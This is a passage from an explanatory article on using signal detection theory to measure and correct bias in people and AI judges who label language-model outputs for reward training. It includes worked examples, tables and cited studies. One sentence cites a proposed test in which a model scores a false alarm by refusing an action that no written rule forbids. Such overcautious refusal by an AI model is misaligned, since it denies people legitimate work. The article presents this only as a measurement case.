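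The method assumes that the trusted labels are right and that both sets of examples come from the same kind of work. In experiments that included a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it outperformed earlier methods for combining the two sources when human labels were scarce. The cheap labels in those experiments came from AI, but labels from a biased team could play the same role. A developer might still prefer to remove more of the bias than the formula suggests, because later optimization can enlarge a small, consistent preference for one style, while random errors don't favor any style.

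### Which remedy changes what

| Remedy | Main effect | Does not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, or balanced gold items with feedback | Moves the labeler's criterion | Flaws the labeler can't recognize |
| Source documents, more time, training with examples | Can raise sensitivity | A criterion that doesn't suit the costs |
| Recalibrated probabilities | Rescales scores, which can move labels across a cut-off | The order of the outputs |
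| Prevalence correction | Adjusts a total | Any individual label |
| Dawid–Skene model | Moves the panel's criterion, and can raise its sensitivity by weighting better labelers more | Blind spots that labelers share |
| Symmetric loss | Limits the influence of wrong labels | A majority that prefers the wrong output |
| Leaving out suspect labels | Removes isolated errors | Errors that similar outputs share |
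| Anchor labels | Fix the zero point and scale of the scores | Bias in the anchors |
| Trusted labels combined with biased ones | Can correct the order of the outputs | The part of the bias that the method leaves in |

### A procedure for one team

Suppose ten labelers each check 1,000 outputs a month. About 5% of the outputs are flawed, and the developer considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm.

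1. **Check a random sample.** Experts examine 400 of the outputs without seeing the labelers' answers. They find 20 flaws, or 5%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points.

2. **Prepare gold items.** Each labeler gets 50 flawed and 100 sound items over two months, without feedback. This raises the share of flaws they see from 5% to about 7%. The flaws come from real outputs where possible and include subtle ones in polished writing.

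3. **Calculate d' and c.** One labeler flags 25 of the flawed items and 2 of the sound ones. After the log-linear correction, d' is about 2.0 and c about 1.0, with standard errors of 0.32 and 0.16. A hierarchical model then combines these results with the rest of the team's.

4. **Compare c with the best criterion.** For these costs and this prevalence, β is 1.9 and the best c is about 0.33. The labeler's c is about four standard errors higher, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

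5. **Choose a remedy.** This labeler can already tell flawed outputs from sound ones fairly well, so the developer changes the instructions and gives feedback on a separate, balanced set of gold items. If c moved all the way to 0.33, the labeler would catch about 12 more flaws per 1,000 outputs and raise about 67 more false alarms. That is worthwhile at ten to one. If d' had been low instead, the developer would start with better access to sources or training with examples.

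6. **Check the gold items against natural flaws.** If the team catches half of the flawed gold items but only 4 of the 20 flaws from the random sample, the gold flaws are probably too easy. The developer replaces them before relying on anyone's d'.

7. **Correct the total.** The team flags 4.9% of all outputs and 4.0% of the random sample, where experts found 5.0%. The prediction-powered estimate of the true share is 4.9% + (5.0% − 4.0%), or 5.9%.

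8. **Protect the reward model.** Three labelers judge some of the same outputs, and a Dawid–Skene model that includes the gold items combines their answers. The developer uses some of the expert labels in training and keeps the others for testing. The test includes pairs in which the flawed output has the more assertive style, and the developer scores those pairs separately.

9. **Measure again after each new model.** Experts draw a fresh random sample and replace the gold items, because the new model's flaws may be harder to see.

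## When does the signal detection model fail to describe labelers?

The procedure above assumes that every output is either flawed or sound and that a labeler judges it on a single scale of evidence. It also assumes that the two evidence curves are equally wide and that the labeler's criterion and effort stay the same throughout a test. Real labeling probably violates all of these assumptions to some degree. Often the violations only make an estimate too high or too low, but sometimes they would lead a developer to choose the wrong labeler, model or remedy.

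### When people disagree about what a flaw is

As the hiring example in the first section showed, people who define a flaw differently can each seem to have poor sensitivity. A "false alarm" may be only a disagreement with whoever wrote the gold labels. Suppose a labeler applies their own definition of "unhelpful" without a single mistake, and that definition covers 80% of the outputs that the developer considers unhelpful and 10% of those that the developer considers fine. Scored against the developer's labels, the labeler has a d' of about 2.1, but the same answers would earn a perfect score if the gold labels came from someone who shared the labeler's definition. When people dispute the definition, the ranking of labelers can reverse depending on whose definition the gold labels follow.

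Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether labelers' answers express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They treat this as a measurement problem that survey researchers and psychologists have studied for sixty years. Some people answer without having an opinion. Others form one on the spot, so their answer depends on how the question is worded. People may also understand the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive.

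There are signs of these problems in two public datasets. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100 out of 100 for harm, and a reworded version at 0. People's ratings of two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

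The inconsistent raters also rated harm about 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would improve a reward model.

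The main reply is that many flaws can be verified. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the standard approach works reasonably well when labelers share a definition, hold stable views and answer through an interface that doesn't distort those views. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) similarly states that one careful person may be enough to judge whether a software tool ran successfully, but that several are needed to judge tone or harmfulness. A written rule can also supply a right answer. In the test Peh and colleagues propose, a candidate raises a false alarm by refusing to take an action that no written rule forbids. Signal detection theory therefore still suits the task of spotting invented sources, bugs and broken rules.

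For contested judgments, a developer can repeat some items later or in different words and see whether each labeler's answers stay the same. This won't detect a labeler who consistently uses a different definition, so the developer also has to ask labelers what they think the question means.

Another option is to keep only the flaws that everyone accepts. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether AI judges notice cultural errors, had native speakers mark faulty passages in AI responses and kept a passage only if all the human validators agreed. This makes the gold labels more reliable but leaves out disputed errors. If a developer treated the remaining text as sound, flagging a disputed error would count as a false alarm.

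### Long outputs and hits for the wrong reason

A long output can contain dozens of statements, and a labeler may flag it because of any one of them. Suppose a labeler judges each statement separately, as labeler B judges outputs, with a 50% chance of catching a false statement and a 2.3% chance of objecting to a true one. If an output has 20 statements and at most one is false, the labeler flags

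1 − 0.977²⁰ = 37% of sound outputs and

1 − 0.5 × 0.977¹⁹ = 68% of flawed ones.

The labeler's d' is 2 for statements but only about 0.8 for outputs, and c falls from 1 to about −0.1. In about a quarter of the hits, the labeler objects only to true statements.

Output length can also distort a comparison between models. This labeler would flag only 11% of sound outputs with five statements but a larger share of longer ones, so a model that writes more would look worse even if its outputs were flawed no more often. If labelers don't read everything, they could instead miss more flaws in longer outputs, which would make the wordier model look better. In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, people found fewer targets as the search area grew, while their false-alarm rate hardly changed. Either error could reverse the ranking of two models, so a developer should compare outputs of similar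 length or have labelers judge them in sections.

Researchers have checked how often AI reviewers are right for the wrong reason. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on computer hardware designs, 94% of 1,309 correct detections named the real defect. Weaker reviewers did worse, partly because they rejected most designs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), 30% to 75% of a weak AI judge's correct rejections of wrong answers were "lucky", meaning the judge had not done the work to justify them.

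Radiology researchers have developed versions of the ROC method that account for location. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* describes three, and the table shows each one adapted to text.

| Method | What the labeler does | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ROC | Rates the whole output | A high rating for a flawed output |
| Location ROC | Rates the whole output and marks the most suspicious passage | A high rating, with the mark on a flaw |
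| Region of interest | Rates each section of the output | A high rating for a section with a flaw |
| Free-response ROC | Marks and rates any number of passages | A mark on or close to a flaw |

A free-response curve plots the share of flaws correctly marked against the average number of wrong marks per output. The labeler in the example would mark 50% of the flaws and average just under 0.5 wrong marks per output. Ordinary ROC analysis gives the same credit to an expert who finds the flaw and a novice who objects to something else, so it needs more data to tell them apart.

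Someone has to decide how close a mark must be to count, and people often mark different places. Researchers measure the overlap with F1, which is 1 for identical sets of marks and 0 for sets with nothing in common. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), agreement between people on the location of translation errors was at most 0.51. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people who marked errors in summaries had F1 scores of 0.28 to 0.34 when their marks only had to overlap, and 0.11 to 0.20 when the error types also had to match.

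A person can also sense a problem without being able to locate it. *Finding cancer in mammograms* tested whether people who had correctly said that a briefly shown mammogram contained a mass could also locate it. When they saw mammograms of dense breasts for a quarter of a second, they located the mass about 11% of the time under strict scoring. When the researchers accepted a wider area, the rate rose to 20%, compared with 9% for guessing. A labeler who flags a flawed output but marks the wrong sentence may therefore have had some evidence of the flaw.

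If the developer discards the flagged output, a hit is just as useful when the labeler points to the wrong part of it. But if someone uses the labeler's comment to correct the output, they may change a true statement and leave the false one in place.

### Evidence curves of different widths

If some flaws are much easier to see than others, the curve for flawed outputs will be wider than the one for sound outputs. Let the sound curve have its peak at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the flawed curve have its peak at μ and a standard deviation of σ. If the labeler's cut-off is at t, then

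z(FA) = −t and z(H) = (μ − t)/σ.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(FA).

This is the straight line from the previous section, and its slope is 1/σ. Unless σ is 1, d' changes whenever the criterion moves.

Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, illustrate this with μ and σ both equal to 1.5. The table includes three of their cut-offs and adds a stricter one.

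| Cut-off, t | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Measured d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95% | 84% | 0.67 |
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 37% | 2.3% | 1.67 |

The labeler's evidence is the same in every row, but d' more than doubles as the labeler becomes stricter. A developer who told this labeler to flag more readily would see d' fall and wrongly conclude that the instruction had made the labeler worse at spotting flaws.

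A measure called dₐ avoids this problem by dividing the distance between the peaks by an average of the two widths:

dₐ = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2].

It is 1.18 in every row. An analyst with only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate has to assume a slope s, and can then calculate dₐ as √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(FA)].

A real example comes from airport screeners whom Sterchi and colleagues told to flag bags more readily. The screeners' average d' for unfamiliar prohibited items fell from 1.63 to 1.27, while their dₐ, calculated with an assumed slope of 0.6, fell from 1.28 to 1.19, which could be due to chance. In a second experiment, confidence ratings from 122 screeners gave an average slope of 0.54. The researchers warn against assuming such a slope for every task, especially a hard one. At low sensitivity, such a slope implies that a lenient observer would flag harmless bags more often than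 dangerous ones.

Miyoshi and colleagues analyzed 11 datasets on people detecting faint patterns or letters. They estimated the widths of the curves from confidence ratings and from response times, treating a faster answer as a more confident one. On average, the curve for trials with a target was 1.4 to 1.5 times as wide as the curve for trials without one, and d' was about 30% higher than dₐ. The gap between d' and dₐ was larger for people with stricter criteria. A developer may already have labelers' response times, but a labeler could also answer quickly because an output is short.

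Unequal widths mostly affect the size of the difference in d' between two labelers with similar criteria, but they can reverse the ranking when the criteria differ. For example, the strict labeler in the last row has a d' of 1.67 and a dₐ of 1.18. A second labeler with μ = 1.8, the same σ and a cut-off of 0.5 catches 81% of flaws and flags 31% of sound outputs. This labeler has a lower d', about 1.4, but a higher dₐ, 1.41. Before choosing between such labelers, a developer should collect ratings and compare dₐ or the areas under the full ROC curves.

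### A criterion that moves during the test

As the section on pay and instructions explained, an unsteady criterion lowers the measured d'. If the criterion varies at random around its average with a standard deviation of k, and the evidence curves are equally wide, then

measured d' = true d' / √(1 + k²).

A labeler with a true d' of 2 and a k of 0.75 would have a measured d' of 1.6. The measured c would shrink towards zero by the same factor.

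Kornbrot (2005) points out in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* that a yes-or-no task can't separate variation in the criterion from variation in the evidence. The answers depend only on the difference between the two, and the variance of that difference is the sum of both variances. A low d' could therefore mean that a labeler sees flaws poorly or applies their criterion inconsistently.

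The criterion can also drift gradually. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* (Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues, 2025) simulated people whose criterion on each trial was partly carried over from the trial before. The drift lowered measured sensitivity. It also made people seem to repeat their previous answer, because a period of leniency produces several similar answers in a row.

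Their model estimates the drift by pooling data across people. In simulations with 50 people, it worked with as few as 500 trials per person. When they fitted it to real data from 20 people, between 81% and 96% of a deviation carried over to the next trial, so half of it would fade within about 3 to 17 trials. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* notes that signal detection theory has no rule for how people update their criterion, so it can measure a shift but not explain it.

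Drift mostly makes labelers look less sensitive than they are, but it can also reverse a comparison between two models if labelers judge one model's outputs before the other's. For example, a labeler with d' = 2 might have a criterion of 0 for a model whose outputs are 10% flawed, then drift to 0.5 for a model whose outputs are 15% flawed. They would flag 23% of the first model's outputs and 16% of the second's, so the worse model would look better. Mixing the two models' outputs in random order prevents this without any statistical correction.

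### Labelers who choose how long to look

Signal detection theory models the evidence a labeler has when they answer, but not how long they spent collecting it. Sequential-sampling models describe how that evidence builds up over time. In the simplest version, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches an upper boundary, where the labeler flags the output, or a lower one, where they pass it. Moving both boundaries outward makes decisions slower and more accurate. A labeler who expects outputs to be sound can start closer to the lower boundary.

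For example, suppose a labeler's evidence moves by one unit per minute on average, up for flawed outputs and down for sound ones, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1 after one minute. The labeler starts at −0.4, slightly inclined to pass the output.

| Boundaries | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.8 | 57% | 5% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| ±1.6 | 91% | 1.7% | 3.5 | 0.4 |

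The more patient labeler takes more than three times as long on average, and has nearly twice the d' and a lower c, even though both labelers gather evidence at the same rate and start with the same inclination to pass outputs. Their c is lower because the initial inclination matters less when a labeler collects more evidence.

Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011), in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, found this pattern when they controlled how long people had to decide. Participants knew which answer would earn more and had to respond within a quarter of a second of a cue. When the cue came very early, they had no sensitivity and should always have chosen the better-paid answer, but they didn't choose it often enough. With later cues, sensitivity rose and leveled off, while the bias toward the better-paid answer shrank but did not disappear.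 They considered three explanations for the effect of reward, and only a shift in the starting point fitted these results.

Instructions can also change effort. When Sterchi's screeners were told to flag bags more readily, their median time to correctly clear a harmless bag rose from 5.9 to 9.5 seconds, although their search itself did not seem to change.

Sequential-sampling models suit quick judgments better than long reviews. A labeler who opens a source document may get decisive evidence all at once, and one who stops halfway through an output has no evidence about the rest.

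Differences in effort can also change which remedy is best. A developer who saw the first row of the table might ask the labeler to flag more readily, which would add false alarms. Paying for more time would reduce both misses and false alarms. The developer could test whether a labeler needs more time or a different criterion by giving them similar gold items, some with a short time limit and others with a long one.
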